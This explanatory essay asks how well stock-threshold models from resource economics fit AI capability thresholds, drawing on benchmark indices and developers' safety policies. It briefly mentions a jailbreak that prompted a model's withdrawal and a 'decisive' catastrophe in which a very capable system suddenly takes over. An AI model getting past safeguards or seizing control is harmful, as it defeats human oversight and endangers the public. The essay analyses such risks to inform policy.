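# Dangerous AI capability levels and stock-threshold models: where the comparison holds and where it fails

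## What is a stock-threshold model, and what does it assume?

A stock-threshold model is a mathematical tool from environmental and resource economics. It is used to work out how much of something to let build up when too much of it sets off a catastrophe and nobody knows how much is too much. The standard case is carbon dioxide in the air. Each year's emissions add to what is already there, and at some level an ice sheet may start to melt past recovery. The same mathematics covers groundwater that turns salty if farmers pump out too much of it, rivers that a fish species needs, and epidemics that can overwhelm hospitals.

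AI developers write "capability thresholds" into their safety policies, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In this view, AI capability is a quantity that rises from one system to the next towards a dangerous level whose position is uncertain. Economists had already modelled this kind of problem, but whether their results apply to AI depends on the assumptions behind them.

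### Stock, flow and hidden threshold

The stock is a quantity that past actions have built up, and the flow is what present actions add to it or take away. For a pollutant, de Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, use about the simplest link between the two:

change in the stock per year = E − αQ

Here Q is the stock, E is the year's emissions and α is the share of the stock removed naturally each year. Suppose a lake holds 400 tonnes of a pollutant and clears 1% of it annually. Emissions of 10 tonnes raise the stock by 6 tonnes in the first year, while emissions of 4 tonnes a year hold it at 400 indefinitely. Emissions can therefore continue without raising the stock, as long as they don't exceed the amount the lake clears each year.

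The hidden threshold, S, is the level of the stock that triggers a catastrophe. Nobody knows where S lies, but people have a probability distribution for it. F(Q) is the probability that S is at or below Q, and the density f(Q) is the probability per unit of stock near Q. A planner, meaning a single decision-maker who controls the stock for everyone, chooses the flow of emissions. Emissions bring benefits because they come with production, but a higher stock does ordinary damage as well as risking the catastrophe. In the basic version, the catastrophe happens as soon as the stock passes S, and lowering the stock afterwards does not undo it.

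### Where the model comes from

*Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size* (Kemp and Long, 2007) credits the economist Murray Kemp with first posing the problem in 1976. In his version, someone owns a cake of unknown size, which stands for a mine or an oil field, and has to choose how fast to eat it. The total eaten so far is the stock, the size of the cake is the hidden threshold, and the catastrophe is that the cake runs out. If the size is known, the best plan is to eat a little less each day, but Kemp showed that this need not hold when the size is uncertain. *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005) later showed that eating less each day is still best if the cake has a maximum possible size and the chance that the next bite is the last keeps rising as the owner eats.

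A cake-eater cannot settle down at a comfortable level, because cake does not grow back. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel took up resources that do replenish themselves, and for those, staying put is a real option. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, open with the snail darter, a previously unknown fish that a zoologist discovered in the Little Tennessee River in 1973, when a $100 million dam there was nearly complete. Their model has a river that farmers and manufacturers draw on and a species that dies out if the water drops below some critical level. (The stock in this case falls towards the threshold, so the formulas below appear there in mirror image.)

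A planner who knows the critical level should draw the river down to exactly that level and stop, unless the benefit of going further outweighs the penalty for extinction, in which case the planner should go past it without stopping. If the critical level is unknown, there is an interval of levels rather than one best level, and the planner should stay at any level inside it. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found the same interval for greenhouse gases. Emissions should equal natural removal when the stock is inside the interval. If the stock starts outside, it should move steadily to the nearer end.

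### Learning by surviving

The interval comes from the way the planner learns. Suppose the stock has climbed to Q and nothing has gone wrong. A crossing would have shown itself at once, so the threshold must lie above Q. The planner strikes out every level up to Q and rescales the probability that remains. The chance that the next Δ units contain the threshold is then

[F(Q + Δ) − F(Q)] / [1 − F(Q)]

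and for a small step this comes to Δ times

h(Q) = f(Q) / (1 − F(Q))

This h(Q) is the hazard rate per unit of added stock, or the chance that one more unit triggers the catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The numerator is the probability the planner originally placed on the threshold lying within that next unit, and the denominator is the probability originally placed on all the thresholds not yet ruled out.

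Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Then F(Q) = Q/100, f(Q) = 1/100 and h(Q) = 1/(100 − Q). The first 10 units carry a 10% risk of crossing the threshold. If the stock reaches 40 without crossing it, the next 10 units carry a risk of 10/60, or 16.7%, because their 10% share of the original probability is now measured against the 60% that remains.

A safe record therefore shows that the levels already reached are safe, but in this example it also means that the next unit is riskier. People tend to expect the opposite, and for some distributions they are right, because the change in risk depends on the shape of F. If the distribution is exponential, the hazard rate is constant, and forty safe units do not change the risk of the forty-first. A planner who is unsure whether the danger is close or very remote can reasonably become less worried as safe units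 accumulate. For example, if the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% per unit, the average starts at about 2.6%. After 40 safe units it has dropped to about 0.7%, because survival has made the higher hazard much less likely. Kumar thinks a constant rate is unrealistic for a finite resource, and a falling one more so. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) also assumes that the rate never falls. That assumption is reasonable for a mine, but it needs an argument where nobody is sure that a threshold exists.

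Every level up to the highest one ever reached is known to be safe. If the stock falls from 40 to 20, it can climb back to 40 without risk. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) uses a climate model in which the planner keeps track of the highest past temperature for this reason.

In the basic model, raising the stock more slowly postpones the danger and spreads it out but does not reduce the total. The risk per year is h(Q) times the number of units added that year, so it is zero whenever the stock does not grow. A planner who goes from 40 to 50 in one year faces the same 16.7% total risk as one who takes ten years.

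Another family of models has no threshold and instead assumes a hazard rate, which is the yearly probability of catastrophe at a given stock. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, trace the difference to two kinds of uncertainty. In a threshold model, the planner doesn't know where a fixed threshold lies. In a hazard-rate model, the catastrophe depends partly on chance, as when a disease outbreak depends on the weather as well as on pollution. The two families differ most when the stock is held constant. With a hazard of 2% a year, a society that holds its stock constant has about a 37% chance of getting through fifty years, and surviving the first 49 makes the fiftieth no safer. In a threshold model, those fifty years carry no risk. Liski and Salanié describe the hazard-rate approach as treating the catastrophe as pending for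 sure, and the threshold approach as treating it as avoided, so far, with certainty. Cutting the stock lowers the danger in a hazard-rate model if the yearly probability rises with the stock. In a threshold model, cutting the stock from a level that has proved safe doesn't reduce the risk, which is already zero.

### The stopping rule

The planner at a safe level Q has two options: stay for ever, or add a small amount Δ and then stay for ever. Adding it brings a gain of G × Δ, where G is the gain per unit. It also brings a chance h(Q) × Δ of a catastrophe that costs L. Dividing by Δ gives the rule:

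advance while G > h(Q) × L, and stop when the two are equal.

Liski and Salanié define the gain G as the immediate benefit of a little more flow, plus the change in yearly well-being from living with a higher stock, valued over the whole future at the planner's discount rate. For a pollutant the second part is negative. If a unit of emissions is worth 3 today and the extra pollution then does 0.1 of harm a year for ever, that harm is worth 2 today at a discount rate of 5%, so G is 3 − 2 = 1. The loss L is the value of staying at Q for ever minus the value of life after the catastrophe, so it covers everything the catastrophe takes away, including future benefits.

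In the earlier example, the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and levels up to 40 are known to be safe. If each unit brings a gain of 1 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 45, the planner should advance while the expected loss from the next unit, 45/(100 − Q), is below 1, which means up to Q = 55.

| Level proved safe | Hazard of the next unit | Hazard × loss of 45 | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
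| 40 | 1.7% | 0.75 | advance |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.90 | advance |
| 55 | 2.2% | 1.00 | stop |
| 70 | 3.3% | 1.50 | stay |
| 90 | 10.0% | 4.50 | stay |

If the stock reaches 55 without incident, the planner stops there, and can stay there safely for ever.

The rule is less cautious than it may look, because it balances gains against losses at the margin and sets no limit on the total probability of catastrophe. Between 40 and 55, the planner runs a 15/60 chance of catastrophe, or 25%. The expected gain is about 13.1 units, a little below 15 because the advance may end early, and the expected loss is 11.25. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-four chance of catastrophe for an expected net gain of under 2 units.

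The stopping level depends heavily on the size of the loss, L. In this example it is 100 − L, so the planner should stop at 40 if the loss is 60, and should not take even the first step from zero if the loss is 100 or more. The shape of the distribution matters as much. If the hazard rate, gain and loss are all constant, the planner should either never start or never stop.

The lower rows of the table show why the model produces an interval. Someone who inherits a stock of 70 that has proved safe should not climb further, since the next unit adds 1.5 in expected loss and only 1 in gain. They should not retreat to 55 either, because that would give up 15 units of gain to avoid a danger they have already ruled out. Two societies with identical beliefs and tastes can thus be right to settle at different levels, because one of them went further in the past without triggering a catastrophe. Liski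 and Salanié prove the general version, which they credit to Tsur and Zemel's 1994 paper. A stock below the stopping level should rise towards it. A stock above the level that would be best if catastrophes were impossible should fall back to that level, because ordinary damage alone makes it too high. A stock between the two levels should stay where it is.

Going a little further to see what happens never gives the planner a reason to revise this plan. Someone who starts at zero can work out in advance that the stopping level is 55, because the only news that can arrive before then is that the stock is still safe, which the formula already takes into account. Tsur and Zemel point out in their 2012 survey that owners of the resource have no reason to change course as information accumulates, unless the catastrophe occurs.

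Applied models use the same logic with more complicated arithmetic. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the damage from a climate tipping point comes from the altered climate, so an extra tonne of carbon does additional harm in two ways. It makes tipping more likely, and it leaves people worse off if tipping happens. In their base-case simulations, the possibility of tipping points raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. These are sizeable changes to a policy that already taxed carbon for its ordinary damage, but they come from one numerical model with one assumed distribution for the threshold.

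### What AI would have to be like

These results depend on six assumptions. The comparison with AI works only if each assumption also holds for AI or the conclusions can be shown to hold without it.

1. There is one accumulating number. Everything above depends on being able to say that the stock is at 40, that 40 is more than 30, and that a level once visited is the same level when visited again. Lemoine and Traeger point out that a threshold can in general depend on several variables at once. Their climate application gets by with temperature alone. If the danger in AI depended on a combination of abilities, a new combination could be hazardous even though each ability on its own had already reached its present level without harm.

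2. The trigger is sharp. Below S there is no catastrophic risk, and just above it the catastrophe is certain. There is some room for softening here. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, have the yearly risk jump from zero to a fixed rate at the threshold, and they defend the jump as a reasonable stand-in for a risk that climbs smoothly but quickly. A risk that grew gradually over the whole range would be another matter. The planner would then have no safe side to stay on, and the hazard-rate models would fit better.

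3. The position is fixed. The threshold is uncertain only because the planner is ignorant of it, and it sits in the same place tomorrow. Survival at 40 last year certifies 40 this year on that condition alone. If outside events can move the threshold down to meet the stock, a society can stand still and be caught anyway.

4. A crossing is seen at once. This lets the planner read silence as proof of safety. Liski and Salanié complain that instant learning "matches the facts in most learning environments quite badly", and both they and Guillouet and Martimort build models in which a catastrophe may already be on its way, unseen.

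5. There is one planner. The rule compares the whole gain with the whole loss, and the decision-maker who applies it can actually stop the stock from growing. Economists have also studied several parties who share one threshold, and there each party's own gain and loss enter the calculation.

6. Survival is the only information. No instrument measures the distance to the threshold, and no tremor comes before the break. All that the planner has, besides the fact of being alive, is the distribution F, chosen before the climb began. The results are correspondingly sensitive to that choice. Stretch the range of possible thresholds in the worked example from 100 to 200 and the stopping level jumps from 55 to 155. Yet a safe record up to 40 barely helps to tell the two ranges apart, since it had a 60% chance of occurring under the first and an 80% chance under the second. Lemoine and Traeger try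 to allow for planners who distrust their own probabilities. In their climate model such distrust raises the best carbon tax slightly, but their analysis shows that in general it can push policy in either direction.

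## Does AI capability accumulate like a stock?

The planner in a threshold model always knows the size of the stock. Carbon in the atmosphere can be measured by sampling the air. For AI, someone first has to decide what the stock is, and there are five plausible candidates: the computing power used to train a model, that computing power adjusted for better methods, a score that combines many tests, the body of knowledge about how to build models, and the number of copies of a model in use.

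A quantity is comparable to carbon in a stock-threshold model only if it builds up from past actions and then persists or declines slowly when those actions stop. It must also be a single measurable number.

| Candidate | Does it accumulate? | Can it fall? | Is it one number? | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only as a running total or a record | The next run can be smaller | Yes | Yes, but developers often keep it secret |
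| Effective compute | Partly, since better methods carry over | Hardly | Yes, by construction | Only by estimate, from test scores |
| Capability index | The record does | Single models can; the record cannot | By assumption | Yes, with wide margins |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Yes | Hardly, once published | No | No agreed unit exists |
| Deployed copies | No, the developer sets the number | Yes, within days | Yes, for each model | By the developer, unless others hold the weights |

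### Compute and knowledge

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, treats every rule as a limit on how a lab uses compute, because outsiders can detect and monitor compute.

Compute does not accumulate, though. A developer that trains a new model from scratch must repeat the whole run, and a thousand small runs do not add up to one large one. The largest run so far comes closer to a stock, but size does not predict ability well. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B, both released in September 2023, have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests. Epoch AI's table lists them at 111.7 and 111.8, each with a margin of several points. The numbers in their names are parameter counts in billions (parameters are the values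 that training adjusts), so Falcon-180B is about 26 times larger. Developers often keep the size of their newest systems secret. OpenAI has not disclosed it for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models.

Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, every later run that uses it counts double. Effective compute is more like a stock, since a developer keeps a good method for all its later runs. But the multiplier can't be measured directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates it from test scores, so the estimate depends on already having a measure of capability.

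Of the five, algorithmic knowledge accumulates most clearly, because researchers build on earlier results without using them up. It has no natural unit, and firms keep parts of it secret. Gan's model includes a stock of safety knowledge and avoids the need for a natural unit by measuring the stock by its effect. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the stock halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much research that takes. The model also allows the stock to lose value, because a technique for testing or controlling one AI model may not work on a later one.

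Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a model of two firms in a development race, write down the stock view in its purest form. A firm's capability at time t is

A(t) = A(0) + ∫ a(s) ds, integrated from 0 to t

where a is the firm's development speed, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing flat out. Capability is everything the firm has ever added. The lake's natural removal, −αQ, has no counterpart here, so a pause leaves A exactly where it was.

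This version also changes what the planner gives up by stopping. With lake pollution, people benefit from the emissions and suffer from the stock that results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit depends on the level of capability, not on how fast it grows, because an existing model goes on earning. The gain G in the stopping rule then consists of the future benefits of a higher level, whereas for a pollutant the future effects of a higher level were the negative part of G. The planner has no reason to go back down from a high level that has proved safe, so the range of levels where staying put is best has no upper end, unless the everyday harms of AI come to outgrow its benefits.

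### How Epoch builds its index

The capability index is the only candidate meant to measure ability directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the June 2026 version of its index from 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks are hard to combine because few models are tested on the same ones, and a test that distinguishes between one year's models is often too easy for the next year's.

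Ho and colleagues, who come from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, get round this by giving each model one ability, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D, and one steepness, α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A statistical fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit gives GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. On a benchmark of difficulty 1.60 and steepness 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 74%. With a steepness of 4, GPT-5 would score over 98%, and the benchmark could barely distinguish it from anything better.

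The fit does not determine a zero or a unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues have to fix the scale using one benchmark. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On that scale the record stood at 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra raised it to 167 in September. Epoch AI puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the separate Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, with 65.

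A steady climb on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold each year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure, including Epoch's index, has units that always represent the same amount of extra ability.

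That objection does only limited harm to the threshold model. If the scale is squared, so that 55 becomes 3,025, each old unit counts as many new ones. The gain per unit and the hazard per unit shrink by the same factor, so the rule G > h × L gives the same stopping point as before. Problems arise when a planner chooses a probability distribution because it looks neutral. A threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 is not equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10,000 on the squared scale. A planner who spreads probability evenly over index points therefore holds different beliefs from one who spreads it evenly over hours of work, and will stop at a different point.

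Published scores on the index can also change. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, which can move a model's score even when its own data have not changed. Gemini 3 Pro stood at 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI table and at 153.06 in the one from September 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI added 13 benchmarks to the collection it tracks, seven of which feed the index. These shifts are small beside the climb of the past three years, but they are a problem for any rule that relies on a fixed number.

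OpenAI has proposed a different single number, the perplexity of its base models. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* reports that the company published this measure over time and suggested it as an aid to pacing development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model is one that has not yet had the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. The measure is cleaner than a bundle of tests, but it leaves out whatever the later training adds. That is a serious gap, because Epoch AI finds that the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024 and links the change to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards successful answers.

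### One dimension or several

The threshold model requires a single order from lower to higher capability, but not equal units. Ho and colleagues assume a single number for simplicity, though they write that this is "of course not the case."

A single number summarizes AI capability fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 scores, 71%. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. The correlation was about the same whether or not the two tests came from the same category. These figures somewhat overstate how well the single number works, because the data span several years and almost any test ranks a model from 2025 above one from 2019. It matters more whether tests agree about models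 released within a few months of each other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The best sum captures about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive, so it reflects better performance across all the benchmarks. The rest is mostly noise, apart from a weak second pattern of high scores on office work and computer use together with low scores on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that show this pattern most strongly are all Claude models, and the five that show it least are all OpenAI models.

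The same article calls the two explanations for the dominant dimension "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The two cases produce nearly the same benchmark scores but have very different implications for a threshold model. A deep ability is a stock that could plausibly have a dangerous level, whereas a contingent one is an average of separately funded abilities, and the pattern can break as soon as a developer spends differently. The article slightly favors the contingent case because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics, though it notes that this is not strong evidence.

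Other researchers disagree even on the number of dimensions. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Ilić found one in the same year. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few of the relevant abilities.

Abilities have not improved together in recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scores 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, against 39.4% for the best of the other models listed, but leads by only about two points on a test of operating a computer. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had gone backwards on many forms of usefulness. That is one user's impression, and a benchmark average would hide such a decline.

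An average score can also hide a dangerous ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable within its field. Its separate cybersecurity index uses many tests that the general index leaves out. A model that had become dangerous only through its hacking ability could therefore have an unremarkable general score.

### Jumps between models

Carbon dioxide rises by a small amount each year and passes through every concentration in between, whereas the capability frontier moves in steps, when a developer releases a better model. In Epoch AI's table, the largest step between record-holders since September 2024 was from o1-mini (136.6) to o1 (142.7), three months later. The next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5, came in steps of 0.3 to 3.2 points, many of them smaller than the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra then added about 4.5 points.

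Weaker versions of a model exist during training, but the public never uses them. Other developers later release models at the skipped levels. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released a month after o1, scored 139.7, about halfway between o1-mini and o1. By then the frontier had passed that level, so R1's record came too late to serve as a warning to anyone about to build o1.

A jump does not add danger by itself, since speed makes no difference to the total risk in the basic model. What the planner loses is the chance to stop halfway. In the earlier example, with levels up to 40 proved safe, a leap of Δ units goes wrong with probability Δ/60. At a gain of 1 per unit and a loss of 45, its expected value is

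Δ × (1 − Δ/60) − 45 × Δ/60 = Δ × (15 − Δ)/60

This is positive as long as Δ is below 15, so the leap should land short of 55, the same stopping level as in the smooth case. The planner can account for jumps of known size, but a developer learns how good a model is only after training it. If the leap is equally likely to be 5 or 25 units, its average size is 15. A certain leap of 15 would break even, but the uncertain one loses 1.7 units on average because the bad outcome loses far more than the good one gains. Steps that vary between 0.3 and 6 index points are closer to the uncertain leap than to the certain one.

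The trend slightly favours the stock model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the lead for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with models staying in first place for a median of about seven weeks, and finds that jumps have become smaller and more frequent. If this continues, progress at the frontier will look more gradual, though GPT-6 Astra suggests that it may not continue.

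### What can be undone

Capability can fall if it means that of a developer's newest model, which can be worse than the one before. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 126.2 and its June version 121.9, though the margins of error overlap. The record capability cannot fall, because it is a maximum over the past, like the highest past temperature that Lemoine and Traeger's planner tracks.

The number of copies of a model at work can drop to zero in an afternoon. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days later the US government, having learned of a jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards), forced Anthropic to withdraw it, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and restored both about 18 days later. The suspension removed the danger that comes from people using the model, but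 the model's weights, the file of parameters that makes up the model, still existed, as did the knowledge of how to make another.

Even that much is impossible once a model's weights are public, because switching off a server does not remove the copies people have downloaded. In the same month Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 with weights that anyone may download and use without restriction. Its index score is 152.0, slightly above that of GPT-5, which had held the record ten months earlier. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the benchmarks, so GLM-5.2's true capability may be lower than its score suggests.

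A pause holds capability at its current level while the lab's compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, the speed of progress depends on the lab's compute and on the capability it already has, because models help with research. In the paper's scenario, compute quadruples each year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. These figures are a forecasting group's judgements, not measurements, but the mechanism needs only that compute keeps growing. A paused lab can therefore progress faster when it resumes, whereas a lake left alone for a year is no easier to pollute afterwards.

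### The best case for the stock, and the best case against

AI capability behaves most like a stock when it is measured at the frontier, the highest level any model has reached. Using the leader's level instead of the sum across developers matters once several of them race. The frontier cannot fall, and the knowledge behind it lasts. Benchmark scores mostly rise together, so one number predicts a large part of what a new model can do. The units of that number are arbitrary, but the stopping rule works with arbitrary units.

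The strongest argument against treating AI capability as a stock is that months of uneventful use of one system are only weak evidence about the safety of another with a similar score. Four hundred tonnes of pollutant in a lake are the same whoever put them there. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 came out three months apart in 2026 with scores of 161.7 and 161.6, but they are different systems with different strengths.

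A single capability score can make an untested combination of abilities look safe. Suppose that danger rises with skill at hacking and at long-range planning, and that two models have proved safe. One scores 60 for hacking and 40 for planning, and the other scores 40 and 60. A third model scores 55 and 45. All three average 50, so anyone judging by the average alone would treat the third as safe. But it plans better than the first model and hacks better than the second, so neither model's record shows that it is safe.

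How often this happens depends on how closely abilities rise together, and benchmark evidence suggests the link is somewhere between loose and fairly tight. If a model's average on the index is higher than that of every earlier model, it must beat each of them on at least one ability, so no single earlier model's record covers all its abilities. A model with a lower average may also have a combination of abilities that no earlier model's record covers.

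## Is there a level of capability at which danger jumps?

Even with a perfect measure of capability, the threshold model would hold only if danger jumped at some value of that measure, so that one side was safe and the other was not. Discussions of AI use "threshold" to mean either a trigger or a line, and only a trigger has this property. A trigger is a fact about the world, a level above which things go badly wrong that did not go wrong below it. A line is a level that people choose, like the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies. On a bend in a road, the speed at which a car skids is a trigger, and the speed limit is a line. Engineers choose the limit with the skid in mind, but they can change it whenever they like.

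### The lines developers have drawn

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds and the safeguards Anthropic plans for each. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 when it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. These definitions come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

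Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet it. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic sees or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

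OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When it published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. The first version also had Low and Medium levels, which *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, defends as a scale that helped people think about how dangerous a model was. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model.

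Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company traces the ways a model could help cause severe harm in a field such as hacking or biological weapons, then identifies the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to that harm.

Nobody has measured how harm rises with capability, so all three companies start from an account of how harm might happen and ask what ability it requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, has since rewritten its policy.

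The wording of the thresholds has also changed. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its AI research threshold means a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In May it reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Both changes may be improvements, but a capability level at which danger jumps would not have moved when the wording changed.

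Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, the numbers go up, and it decides whether the new model is over the threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but wants to know which higher number would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

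### What would make a line a trigger

| Line | Danger would jump there if |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | many people want a known weapon and lack only the skill to make it |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | a shortage of experts is all that holds back new weapons |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | a doubled pace sets off a process that keeps speeding itself up |
| OpenAI's High | a little more help overwhelms defences that were coping |
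| OpenAI's Critical | a new route to harm works as soon as a model opens it |
| Google DeepMind's levels | the least ability needed for severe harm is also enough to cause it |

OpenAI defines High capability as increasing an existing danger, which suggests that the danger rises gradually. Its Critical level is closer to a trigger because it involves a new route to harm, and a route either exists or doesn't. Google DeepMind's method identifies an ability that a model needs in order to contribute to a particular harm. If the analysis is right, a model below that level cannot contribute to the harm, but a model above it may still lack something else the harm requires.

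The absence of a catastrophe since Anthropic judged its model to have reached CB-1 does not show that CB-1 is in the wrong place. The generally released version blocks certain biology tasks, and only vetted users get a less restricted one, so nobody has observed what would happen if everyone had the ability without the safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. If he is right, capability alone does not determine where a trigger lies.

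The AI research threshold is the most interesting case, because feedback can produce a real critical value. Suppose that each unit of progress made by people leads to r further units through better AI tools, that each of those leads to r more, and so on. For r below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. There is an abrupt change at r = 1, where the sum no longer has a limit, at least until researchers run out of computing power or ideas. But Anthropic's line is at a doubling, which in this simple calculation means r = 0.5, where nothing changes abruptly. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private risk report of August 2026. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly affects the danger, though it matters a good deal for whether Anthropic's policy applies.

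### A step, a slope or a slow build-up

The basic threshold model assumes a step, from no catastrophic risk to certain catastrophe.

If each increase in capability adds a little risk, a threshold is still useful. The chance of a crash rises smoothly with the amount of alcohol in a driver's blood, but the law needs a specific limit. Drivers just under that limit are not much safer than drivers just over it. If AI risk rises in the same way, a developer that treats its threshold as the point where danger jumps would do too little below it, and might think that passing it by a small margin is a disaster.

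In a third shape, danger depends on how long harm has been building up. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a very capable system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, lesser harms such as manipulation, insecurity, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken a society's institutions, until a shock the society would once have survived brings it down.

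The stock-threshold model can describe this case too, but the stock is damage, and capability takes the place that emissions had for the lake. Suppose that AI at today's level does 6 units of damage a year and society repairs a tenth of the existing damage each year:

change in damage per year = 6 − 0.1 × damage

Damage then climbs towards 60, the level at which repair equals new harm. If institutions fail when damage reaches 50, they fail in the eighteenth year even if capability never rises again. If they fail only at 70, they never fail at this level of capability. The capability index is flat in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

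No one has measured the damage or the rate of repair, and it's unclear whether harms as different as job losses and election manipulation can be added into one quantity. Still, the example shows that the absence of a capability level that triggers a jump in danger is not reassuring in itself.

### Why a pause lowers one kind of risk and not another

The type of risk determines what a pause can achieve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which presents an economic model of technology in general, distinguishes two types. State risk comes from existing technology and accumulates for as long as people live with it. Step risk, which the paper calls transition risk, comes from developing new technology.

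With state risk, the hazard rate depends on the technology level A, and the probability of getting through to a given date is

S = e^(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over time

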